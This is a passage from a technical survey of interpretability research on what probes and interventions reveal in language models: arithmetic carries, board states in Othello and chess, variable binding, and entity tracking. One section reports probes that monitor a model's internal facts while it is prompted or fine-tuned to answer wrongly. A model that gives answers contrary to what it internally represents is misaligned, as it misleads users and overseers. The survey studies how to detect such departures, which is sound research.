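None of the three mechanisms needs the carry from the units to the tens in 17+25. Neurons for "results in the forties" and "results ending in 2" can support 42 without it. Addition on the 100-circle gives 42 directly, and addition on the 10-circle passes 0 without leaving a record of it. Combining an estimate with an exact last digit doesn't require a carry either.

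A probe could still predict the carry very well, because it follows from values the model does have. In a two-digit sum, the units carry exactly when the answer's last digit is smaller than the last digit of either operand, for example when the answer ends in 2 and an operand ends in 7. This may be why the carry did so poorly in Mueller and colleagues' swaps, even though it is easy to compute.

Models that write one digit per token, by contrast, start with the leftmost digit and have to anticipate carries from the right. In 147+255=402, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 9. The first digit of the answer is 4 only because the units produce a carry that turns the 9 into a 10. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only one digit ahead, in which case they would take into account the 9 but not the carry from the units. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025)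 reports that models have largely independent circuits for different digit positions, and suggests that separate mechanisms handle the carries.

*The Shape of Addition* offers the most detailed account, based on Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. It proposes that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" instead of a whole-number carry. To calculate this, one divides the sum of the next column to the right by 10, the one after that by 100, and so on, then adds the results. For the hundreds column of 147+255, it is

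9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02

The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. If the model's estimate contains random error with standard deviation σ, the chance of getting the carry wrong is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of the potential and Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable is more than x standard deviations above its mean. The study estimated σ at about 0.05. That gives an error rate of 34% at 1.02, 2% at 1.10 and almost zero at 1.50. The model's off-by-one errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

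In the final layer, probes read the carry with 96.8% accuracy and the last digit of the column's own sum with 98.6%. The study then combined the two probes' outputs to correct the model's answers. Using the true carry with the probe's column sum gave 96.0% correct digits, while using the true column sum with the probe's carry gave only 90.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from the carry.

The causal evidence is weaker. In the study, moving activations from the average for "digit 4, carry 1" towards the average for "digit 5, carry 2" changed the model's output from 4 to 5. But this shift changes the output digit as well as the carry, and in the final layer, moving activations directly towards the digit 5 would have had the same effect.

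An interchange intervention could distinguish the two. With 147+255=402 as the base and 347+252=599 as the source, the hundreds column receives a carry of 1 in the base and 0 in the source. Replacing the base's carry with the source's before the model writes its first digit should change that digit from 4 to 3. Copying the source's finished digit would give 5, and copying its hundreds sum would give 6, because the base's carry would still be added. The label program should also store the carry potential, since a model may represent that value, here 1.02, without having computed a carry of 1.

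### Correct answers and predicted answers

When a model makes an arithmetic mistake, the answer it is about to write differs from the correct one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested probes for both answers in Gemma 2 2B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. The probes predicted the first digit of each answer from the activation at the equals sign. The dataset had 800 problems, balanced so that the model got half of them wrong.

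In the last few layers, the best probes predicted the model's own digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. Half the model's answers were wrong, so a probe that predicted the correct digit this often must have found it on roughly 80% or more of the problems the model failed.

The probe might have done the addition itself. To check this, the researchers trained probes at layer 5, which read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. If the probes were just adding the operands, they should have succeeded at layer 5 too. This check is sensible, but later layers might hold the operands in a form that is easier to add, and a probe with 560 training examples might fail to learn addition from the earlier form. The researchers conclude only that the probes refine partial, noisy information about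 the result.

Comparing the predicted and correct digits gave an error detector that was right more than 90% of the time. Detectors trained on bare sums also reached about 85% accuracy on individual steps in written solutions to school word problems. But when the researchers asked the model to redo flagged steps, it corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors. Either the model can't easily use the information the probe reads, or the probe computed part of the answer itself.

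A decoder should learn the model's predicted answer and the correct answer as separate labels. The researcher can check the predicted answer against the model's output, but testing the correct-answer label still requires an intervention on problems that the model gets wrong.

### Which labels to use

| Label | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | Replacing them with a fitted helix in GPT-J, with similar results in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Defensible, but the text already gives them |
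| Final answer to one sum | Probes and neuron interventions in Llama 3 8B, helix replacements in GPT-J | Defensible at the last token in later layers |
| Last digit or approximate size of the answer | Neuron types and circular features in the same models | Reasonable, but swap each one separately first |
| Correct answer when the model is wrong | Probes in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B | Needs an intervention |
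| Running total, with written steps | Probes in nine models, whole-activation swaps | Defensible only just before the model writes it |
| Running total, with vector steps | Replacing vectors in one CODI model | Defensible for that model and problem type |
| Running total, with no steps | Swaps in a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, weak probe results in Qwen2.5-7B | Test on each new model |
| Carry | Probes and an ambiguous steering test in Qwen3-4B, poor swap results in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 | Test on each new model, along with the carry potential |

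Labels for the operands and the final answer are the safest but least useful, because the operands are already in the prompt and the model is about to output the answer. In the running prompt, c=14 at the last token is fine for checking that the training setup works. The label b=7 is more useful, but for a pretrained model that answers immediately, the researcher still has to verify it.

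## Board states in games

The list of moves in a board game determines the position of every piece without giving it explicitly. A short program can replay the moves and record the contents of each square, which gives dozens of task variables after every move. Researchers have tested these labels more thoroughly than arithmetic labels, mostly on small transformers trained from scratch only on game records.

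### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour depends on much of what has happened since a player placed it.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token named one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The model wasn't given the rules or the layout of the board, so it had no built-in information that B4 is next to C4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The rate was 0.02%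 for a model whose training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, so memorization alone can't explain its accuracy.

The labels were black, white or empty for each of the 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on three networks, including one trained on roughly 110,000 championship games. These are the error rates per square at each probe's best layer:

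| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The larger probe did far better on the network trained on random games but failed on the untrained network, which suggests that it wasn't computing the board from the moves by itself.

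To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues altered one square at a time, using gradient descent to adjust the activation at the last move until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board. The label program then listed the N legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues compared these with the model's top N predictions, counting both the legal moves that were missing and the illegal moves that were included.

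Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. In one respect this is better evidence than a high score from distributed alignment search. The probe was trained only to decode the board, not to produce the predicted moves, so an edit to an unrelated variable would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves.

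### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board if pieces were labeled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. This change raised the share of squares their linear probes got right from at most 75.0% to 99.6% at the best layer.

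The reason is simple algebra. Write m = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and m = −1 for an opponent's disc. Write t = 1 when Black is about to move and t = −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then

colour = m × t

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, and if the two are independent, no weighted sum of them says anything about their product. The probe can still find the empty squares, which make up a little under half the board on average over a game. If it found all of them and guessed the colour of every disc, it would score about 73%, close to what the linear probes managed.

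Relabelling also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation at each layer, without gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

Whether the latest move flipped a given disc is another label that a designer might easily have left out. Linear probes could read it well from the middle layers, and subtracting its direction cut the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. So this variable also affects the model's predictions, although less cleanly than the board does.

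A researcher who tried only a linear probe with black and white labels would have concluded that the variable was absent and dropped it, even though the model uses it. The edits also make it unlikely that the probe with "mine" and "yours" labels succeeded by chance, since edits based on such a probe wouldn't produce the right legal moves.

### A board assembled from local rules

The label program replays the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT can't do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board once per move would take about 60 layers, and the model has eight.

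One group of researchers examined parts of the network and found a neuron that responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The neuron pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved. That is often right, since a disc on A4 may well trap discs along that row, but the neuron also responds when B4 or C4 already belonged to that player. Later layers then have to correct the error. The rule applies only to this row, unlike a general rule for flipping discs.

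The group also found neurons in the later layers that each respond to patterns that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the model relies on many such rules, but they couldn't exclude the possibility that it also uses a more general method.

The board can still be a good label. If the rules together give the right value for E6, and changing that value changes the model's moves, the label is true at that layer regardless of how the model computed it. But the rules will probably fail in unusual positions, and the board at an early layer may contain errors that later layers correct.

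Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly and the first layer at which the model's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when they counted only the squares needed to make each legal move legal. This is a problem for the view that the model always works out its moves from the board state. The model may have a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves.

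Editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several mechanisms, or that it first makes a rough prediction and then refines it using the board. In either case, the same board label seems to describe more of the model's computation on move 15 than on move 50.

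### Enough of the board to move

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reproduced the linear probes and achieved near-perfect edits. Results are weaker for human games. Li and colleagues' probes made more than five times as many errors on them as on random games, and Nanda and colleagues' techniques also worked poorly on them, although the model had far fewer games to learn from.

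Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and can't show how a model arranges the board as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and looked for a linear map to align one model's final-layer activations with another's. They report up to 99% accuracy without using any matched pairs, and take this as stronger evidence that the models learn the board.

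I think it supports a narrower claim, because models trained to predict the same legal moves could learn similar features without any of them tracking every disc. The error rates are another reason for doubt. With the full set of random games, all the models predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board, fine-tuned a model on a small sample of games labelled this way, and repeated the process with many random assignments. A model that relies on the board should treat move sequences alike when they lead to the same board, and should be able to treat different boards differently. They scored each ability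 so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.708). It scored 0.624 for distinguishing different boards, well below the untrained network's 0.843. Training on Othello lowered this second score in all five architectures tested.

The models seem to have merged boards that allow the same moves. Their predictions for two different boards were more alike when the boards had the same legal moves, and the difference was statistically significant for every model. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned models to output the board, and many of the wrong boards still had exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that a model often recovers "enough of" the board to calculate its next move.

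In arithmetic, Belay's probes could similarly recover only the part of an intermediate value that affected the answer. It is less clear how far Vafa and colleagues' result applies to a decoder, because fine-tuning changes the model, and a model might hold the full board in its activations without using it for a new task. Nanda and colleagues' probes were right on 99.6% of squares, which suggests that most of the board is in the activations. But Vafa and colleagues give a good reason to doubt the labels for squares that don't affect the next move.

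### Chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the same approach to chess, using 16 million human games. The models read each game one character at a time, as text such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`. The larger of the two models had 16 layers and played legal moves 99.8% of the time.

Each chess square has 13 possible classes: six kinds of piece for each side, plus empty. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on the larger model and 74.7% on an untrained copy. They were most accurate at about layer 12 of 16 in the larger model and at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller one.

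For the edits, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. Without the edit, 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on a board with the piece missing, mainly because the model kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal.

An edit could achieve much of that just by making the model less likely to move that piece, without changing its record of the board. The results on the original board help rule this out. After the edit, 14.6% of the model's moves were illegal on the original board, often because it moved another piece onto the square it now treated as empty. Only 8.0% were illegal on the altered board, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only if the piece was gone. The edits also had side effects, such as making the positions of other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

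This work concerns the current positions of the pieces. Chess networks may also represent future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found evidence of this in the engine Leela Chess Zero (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

### Opponents that look for errors

A model can be almost perfect in ordinary games and still fail in rare positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such positions by having chess models play against opponents designed to make them fail. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 models, combining six sets of games with four training methods, and none was sound.

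Each opponent played White and made only legal moves. The strongest one picked the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picked the move that caused the largest error in a board decoder, a linear probe on the model's last layer. The table shows how often each opponent forced an error from two models trained only to predict the next token. The second model's games began with 60 random legal moves.

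| How the opponent chose its moves | Model trained on 10 million random games | Model trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| At random | 67.3% | 49.5% |
| Misleads the board decoder most | 54.1% | 24.5% |
| Least likely move according to the model | 51.6% | 37.4% |
| Most likely legal move according to the model | 17.2% | 35.1% |

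In ordinary test games, both models made legal moves more than 99.8% of the time. When games started with openings from its training games instead of random ones, the model trained on human games lost to the strongest opponent a little under 40% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity argue that this model had seemed sound mainly because its moves kept bringing games back to familiar positions.

These percentages count whole games, so a game counts as a failure after a single mistake among dozens of moves. The strongest opponent beat the model trained on random games 97.2% of the time, but forced an illegal move in only 44.5% of games. Its other wins came from the model wrongly predicting that the game had ended.

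In these two models, misleading the board decoder caused fewer errors than playing at random. It should have caused more errors if the models chose their moves using the board that the decoder reads.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves this opponent forced would have been legal on the decoded board. Only 14.4% would have been legal for the model trained on random games, and 19.3% for the model trained on human games. The decoded board was therefore usually accurate enough to show that the model's move was illegal.

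Some models were trained together with the decoder and rewarded for making the board readable. With the larger datasets, this raised the decoder's accuracy to almost 100% but made the models hardly any more reliable. The strongest opponent still beat the jointly trained version of the random-game model 97.6% of the time. A variable can therefore become almost perfectly readable without becoming much more useful to the model.

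Balogh and Jelasity calculated which small change to the last layer would most affect the decoded board and which would most affect the next token. The two changes were in almost perpendicular directions in every model. They conclude that in most of the models the decoded board has no causal role in choosing the next token.

That conclusion seems right for the last layer, but it doesn't contradict Karvonen's edits. His probes did best well before the end of the network. By the last layer, a model may have already computed its move and still carry a copy of the board that it no longer uses. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the activations or train decoders on the middle layers, so their results don't show what happens there. A researcher who wants board labels should take activations from the middle layers and be wary of high decoder accuracy on the last layer.

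Their decoders also show how empty squares can inflate accuracy. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the separately trained decoder got 95.5% of all squares right, but only 88.1% of squares where there was a piece or the decoder reported one. For a model trained on 500,000 random games, the figures were 84.2% and 60.1%.

### Known boards as a test

All the probes above were trained on the program's labels. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024) describes a way to use those labels only for testing. It uses Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and its eight neighbours. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, receives a starting grid and learns to predict a later one, such as the fourth. A decoder at the end turns the network's hidden state into a picture of the grid.

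After training, the researchers feed the decoder the hidden states from earlier steps. They hypothesize that the decoder will produce something close to the grid at an intermediate step. Those grids are available from the program, but neither the network nor the decoder was trained on them.

Three live cells in a row make a good test case. They alternate between a horizontal and a vertical line at each step, so the starting grid and the grid after four steps are both horizontal. If the decoder drew a vertical line from the state after one step, it couldn't be showing the start or the end. It also couldn't have learned to produce that grid from intermediate labels, because it never had any.

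A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might store intermediate grids in a format the decoder can't read. This risk is greater in an ordinary transformer, where each layer has its own weights and the format can change between layers. For Othello, the closest equivalent would be to train a decoder on one stage of the game and test it on another.

### Labelling squares instead of boards

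A probe's high average accuracy over ordinary games doesn't show that the model relies on the whole board in every position, or even that the whole board is readable. If a probe were 99.6% accurate per square and its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right only 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, so the probe would get more boards entirely right but make more errors per board on the rest.

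An edit tests whether the model has a record of a square only if changing the disc there would change the legal moves. Suppose that in some position, changing the disc on E6 would make one more move legal, while changing the disc on A1 would make no difference. The program predicts a new set of moves for the E6 edit, which the model's output can be checked against. For the A1 edit, it predicts the same moves as before, so the edit would appear to succeed even if the model had no record of A1.

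Li and colleagues edited each square and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the model's top move. In the model trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal had large effects, and the others almost always had smaller ones. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

The label program can record which squares affect the legal moves in each position. It changes each disc in turn, lists the legal moves again and marks that disc's square if the list changes. The researcher then tests edits on the marked squares, separately for early, middle and late positions, and keeps the labels that pass. This produces verified labels such as "E6 is mine at this layer", with fewer in some positions than in others.

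A decoder trained on that set should answer questions about single squares. If it has to describe the whole board, training will reward a plausible guess for A1 as much as a reading of E6. Games in the style of Balogh and Jelasity would make a good final test, because the model's record of the board is most likely to differ from the program's in those games.

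## Variable bindings and entity attributes

A label such as "E6 is mine" always refers to the same square on a board, but ordinary text has no fixed squares for labels to refer to. For `Ann lives in Peru. Bo lives in Laos.`, a decoder has to identify both people, both countries, and which country goes with which person. Researchers call this pairing a binding. A decoder that identified the names but guessed the pairing would be right half the time, because `Ann lives in Laos. Bo lives in Peru.` contains the same words.

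The text states both facts, so they aren't task variables like b=7, and a decoder could recover them by text inversion. They are still a sensible starting point, because tracking an object from box to box also requires pairing it with the right box.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks each pair with a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. Ann and Peru get the first tag, and Bo and Laos get the second. To answer a question about Bo, the model finds the country with the same tag as Bo. In their account, the tag is a vector that the model adds to the activation:

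activation at `Ann` = f(Ann) + e₁  activation at `Peru` = g(Peru) + c₁

activation at `Bo` = f(Bo) + e₂  activation at `Laos` = g(Laos) + c₂

Here f and g represent the words, while e and c are the tags for names and countries. The tags depend on the order of the pairs, not on the words.

If this is right, adding c₂ − c₁ to the activation at `Peru` and subtracting it from the activation at `Laos` should make the model answer that Ann lives in Laos. Nobody can observe the tags directly, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt took the average activation at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first, so that the countries themselves cancelled out. They then edited the activations of LLaMA-30b in this way and scored its answers against the original text:

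| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairing, as the account predicts. Random vectors have no effect, so the reversal isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

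Two other tests support the idea. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activation at a country with one from a text about different people, the model assigned the new country to the original person. When they altered the model's position information to move the two names past each other, the answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't simply matching each name with the nearest country.

The first of these tests affects which labels are suitable for training. The activation at `Peru` seems to hold a country and a tag, but no record of Ann that the model uses. A decoder that receives only this activation can't be expected to say who lives in Peru, and training it on the label "Ann" would mostly teach it to guess. It needs the activations at both `Ann` and `Peru`, or one from the end of a question about Ann, after the model has looked up the answer.

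The tags also work across tasks. On texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with differences measured on other tasks. Using differences from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, and using those from a task about fruit restored it to 80%, compared with 88% for the original task and 33% for guessing. Differences from short biographies, whose attributes are several tokens long, gave only 47%. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, but they found a question-answering task that relied on a different mechanism.

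A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), covers nine models and ten binding tasks. It reports that looking up a pair by its position works well at the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models depend more on two other mechanisms with sharper signals. A text about two people has no middle, so a label that passes every test on such texts may still fail on a list of ten.

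### A closed world of people, countries, foods and jobs

The closest precedent for a decoder trained on computed labels is the system trained in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which builds on binding IDs. The system takes a model's activations on a short text and outputs a list of facts, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

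The label program has 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. For each text, it picks two of each and assigns each person a country, a food and an occupation. It then fills in a template with one short sentence for each of these six facts. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites each text as a one-paragraph story and translates the story into Spanish. The labels stay the same, so the researchers have exact labels for text that doesn't follow a template.

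Feng and colleagues trained probes for the 131 individual words and handled the pairing separately. A single classifier for whole facts would need 4,260 classes, one for each pairing of a name with a country, food or occupation.

The probe for countries has one direction per country, which is the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe outputs the country whose direction matches the activation best, or nothing if no match passes a threshold. The other three probes work the same way.

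The program can label a text as mentioning Italy but can't identify which token's activation represents Italy. To find out, Feng and colleagues compared pairs of texts that differed in one word. They multiplied the change in each activation by the gradient of the model's answer to estimate how much each activation contributed to the change in the answer. Most of the information was at the word itself, in the middle layers, so they trained the word probes at layer 20 of 40. The target model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

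### Finding the binding subspace

To pair the words up, the decoder needs a measure of whether two activations carry matching tags. Feng and colleagues derived one from the model's own behaviour:

1. Take a text about two people and move both names' tags to their midpoint, then do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and gives the right answer an average probability of 0.5.
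2. Add a vector x to the first name's activation and subtract it from the second's. Do the same to the countries with another vector, y.
3. Ask where each person lives, and call the average probability of the two correct answers F(x, y).
4. Calculate how strongly x and y work together to raise F.

Pushing only the names apart gives them different tags, but the countries have nothing to match. F rises only if x and y correspond. For small changes, this can be written as

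F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

where H is a matrix that records which name directions match which country directions. It is the second derivative of F, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y (part of what mathematicians call the Hessian). Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest directions in H, out of 5,120. Two activations count as bound if they are similar along those directions.

The decoder then produces its output by finding all the names and attributes in the text and assigning each attribute to the name whose activation is most similar to the attribute's in the binding subspace.

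Feng and colleagues checked the subspace with interchange interventions on texts about three people. Swapping the activations' components along the 50 directions between any two names swapped their countries, even though the Hessian method had used only texts about two people. Distributed alignment search found directions that worked for the first two people but couldn't swap the second with the third. However, similarity measured in the Hessian subspace didn't clearly separate the second person from the third either, and Feng and colleagues say the subspace may be too noisy for more than two people.

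### Results on stories and translations

The next table uses the target model's own answers to questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" as a comparison. An output counts as exactly right if it contains all six correct facts and no others. The overlap score is more lenient: it is the number of facts in both the output and the label, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Text | Model's answers: exact | Model's answers: overlap | Probes: exact | Probes: overlap |
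|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Story | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish translation | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Template, after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Story, after "Always answer the opposite" | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Translation, after "Always answer the opposite" | 6% | 0.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Translation, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

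Much of the drop in accuracy on harder texts comes from errors in identifying the words. The food probe got both foods right in every template text, but in only 85% of the stories and 58% of the translations. If the four word probes made their errors independently, they would find every word in 68% of the stories and 35% of the translations. The complete output was right in 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations, so when every word was found, the pairing would have been right in about four fifths of the stories and three quarters of the translations.

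The binding subspace was essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a 50-dimensional subspace from distributed alignment search, the overlap on template texts fell from 0.99 to 0.35, about the level expected from random pairing. That comparison is a little unfair because the search is designed to find directions that can be swapped, not directions along which a name resembles its country.

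It is also unclear whether the decoder was trained only on templates. One appendix says the thresholds were chosen on template texts, while another says they were chosen on samples of the stories and translations. If the second description is correct, this choice gave the probes some advantage on those harder texts.

The probes still worked when extra phrases separated a name from its country, and on sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively." But they got both countries right only 44% of the time when the text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". Random pairing would score 25%, and pairing by order of mention would score 0%, so the subspace seems to mix true binding with order of mention. In 78% of the errors, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each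 country raised the score to 76%.

### When the model's answer departs from its text

Feng and colleagues mainly claim that the probes stay accurate even when the model answers incorrectly. After the prefix "Always answer the opposite", the model almost never got all six facts right, but the probes did as well as before. Feng and colleagues also trained a version of the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Its answers were always wrong, while the probes' overlap score fell only from 0.78 to 0.68.

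This suggests that the facts remain in the activations at the words that state them, and that the errors arise later. But the text also states the correct facts, so a text-only baseline that ignored the prefix could have listed them too. These two tests therefore don't show that the probes give a monitor anything it couldn't get by reading the text.

A test for gender bias used texts that state the genders of two people with different jobs, sometimes against the stereotype, as with a male nurse and a female CEO. The model's answers were much more accurate when the genders fit the stereotypes, and the probes showed the same bias to a smaller degree. Random probe errors would affect both kinds of text equally, so part of the bias seems to enter when the model forms the binding, and part when it answers. A label program would record "the CEO is female" whenever the text said so, and some of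 those labels would be false of the model's activations.

### Objects that change places

Facts that change during the text make better labels, because the text may never state their final values. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for such facts in two settings. In Alchemy, a text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions. If the third beaker starts with four units of blue liquid and an instruction drains two, its label is "2 blue". In TextWorld, a text adventure game, the labels cover facts such as whether a door is locked.

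For Alchemy, the probe took the activations at the words that first described a beaker and chose among all the beaker's possible final states. Slides by Andreas (2021) break the accuracy down by token. In two models, accuracy was highest at the colour word in the beaker's own description (74.3% and 67.9%) and fell to 32–36% at the amount and colour of the next beaker. The probe therefore recovered a beaker's final state best from the words describing that beaker, although those words give its starting state. Some of this accuracy may come from the words alone, because a beaker that no instruction changes still matches its description.

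The models were BART and T5, whose encoders let each token use the text both before and after it. In a model where each token can use only earlier text, the same labels would be wrong at those tokens, because the instructions come later.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) questions how much the probes reveal. Its tests of such models' predictions gave less favourable results than the probes did, which suggests that the models either don't capture the state or don't use it.

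Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked at this in newer models. Their texts put objects in seven boxes and then add, remove or move some of them. A text ends with an unfinished sentence such as `Box 1 contains the`, which the model has to complete. They trained linear probes on the activation at that last `the`, for each of 100 possible objects:

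- The global probes predicted which box the object was in, or that it was in none.
- The local probes predicted only whether it was in the box that the text asks about.
- The mention probes predicted whether the text had mentioned it.

Most objects don't appear in each text, so Tang and colleagues scored the probes only on the objects mentioned. In CodeLlama-13B, the local probes reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The global probes stayed below 30%, compared with 12% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The mention probes did well, so the activation records which objects have come up but hardly anything about where they all are.

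Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant objects all at once when it reaches the question. If it updated the requested box one operation at a time as the activation passed through the layers, the box's earlier contents should be most readable in earlier layers. They found no such sequence. They also failed to find the updated contents of a box at the words of the operation that changed it.

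But the models often failed the task. For the probes, Tang and colleagues gave them only the text to complete, with no instructions or worked examples. CodeLlama named exactly the right objects in at most 28.5% of texts, even excluding boxes that should be empty. Llama did so in 26% to 56%, depending on the number of operations. Two worked examples raised Llama's accuracy to between 57% and 91%. A model that solves the task reliably might represent the boxes' contents more accurately, so the global probes would be worth repeating with examples in the prompt.

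Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) got a different result with small models that they fine-tuned to track a series of permutations. According to Tang and colleagues, those models combined the changes step by step through the layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that updating a state is less necessary when the text names the objects explicitly, as their own texts do, because the model can retrieve the names from earlier in the text.

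### How a model removes an object

Tang and colleagues also examined single operations that add or remove an object. Adding an object binds it to a box, much as the original description does. Removing one seems to attach a "removed" tag to the object's word, which lowers the object's ranking among possible answers to questions about any box.

A probe could tell from the activations at either the object's word or the box number whether an object had been removed, and it was more accurate at the box number. But the model used the information at the object's word. It included the object in its answer again when Tang and colleagues erased the removal tag there, in the early layers, but still left the object out when they erased the tag at the box number.

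In the original texts, each object appears only once, so removing it everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of text where this shortcut would fail, and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out:

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes a hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and an instruction removes one | 56% | 27% |
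| An instruction removes a peach, and the next puts it back in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer corrected 66% of CodeLlama's failures in the first row and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the order of the instructions matters.

These findings rule out several labels that a program could easily generate, at least for these models and prompts:

| Label | Where the activation comes from | Verdict |
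|---|---|---|
| Location of every object | Last token | Drop |
| Contents of the box in question | Last token | Promising, but test by intervention |
| Contents of a box after each operation | Words of that operation, or successive layers at the last token | Drop |
| Removed from a particular box | Box number | Drop, since the model doesn't seem to use it |
| Removed from any box | Object's word, early layers | Keep for texts with one operation |

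The program can compute all five labels exactly. A decoder trained to list the contents of all seven boxes from the activations at the last token would have to infer the contents of six boxes from the objects it can identify as mentioned in the text, or make them up.

### Who did what to whom

A binding can also connect people to their roles in an event. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words, but the agent (the person who acts) is different. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small part of the residual stream, which researchers can translate into words, also holds these roles.

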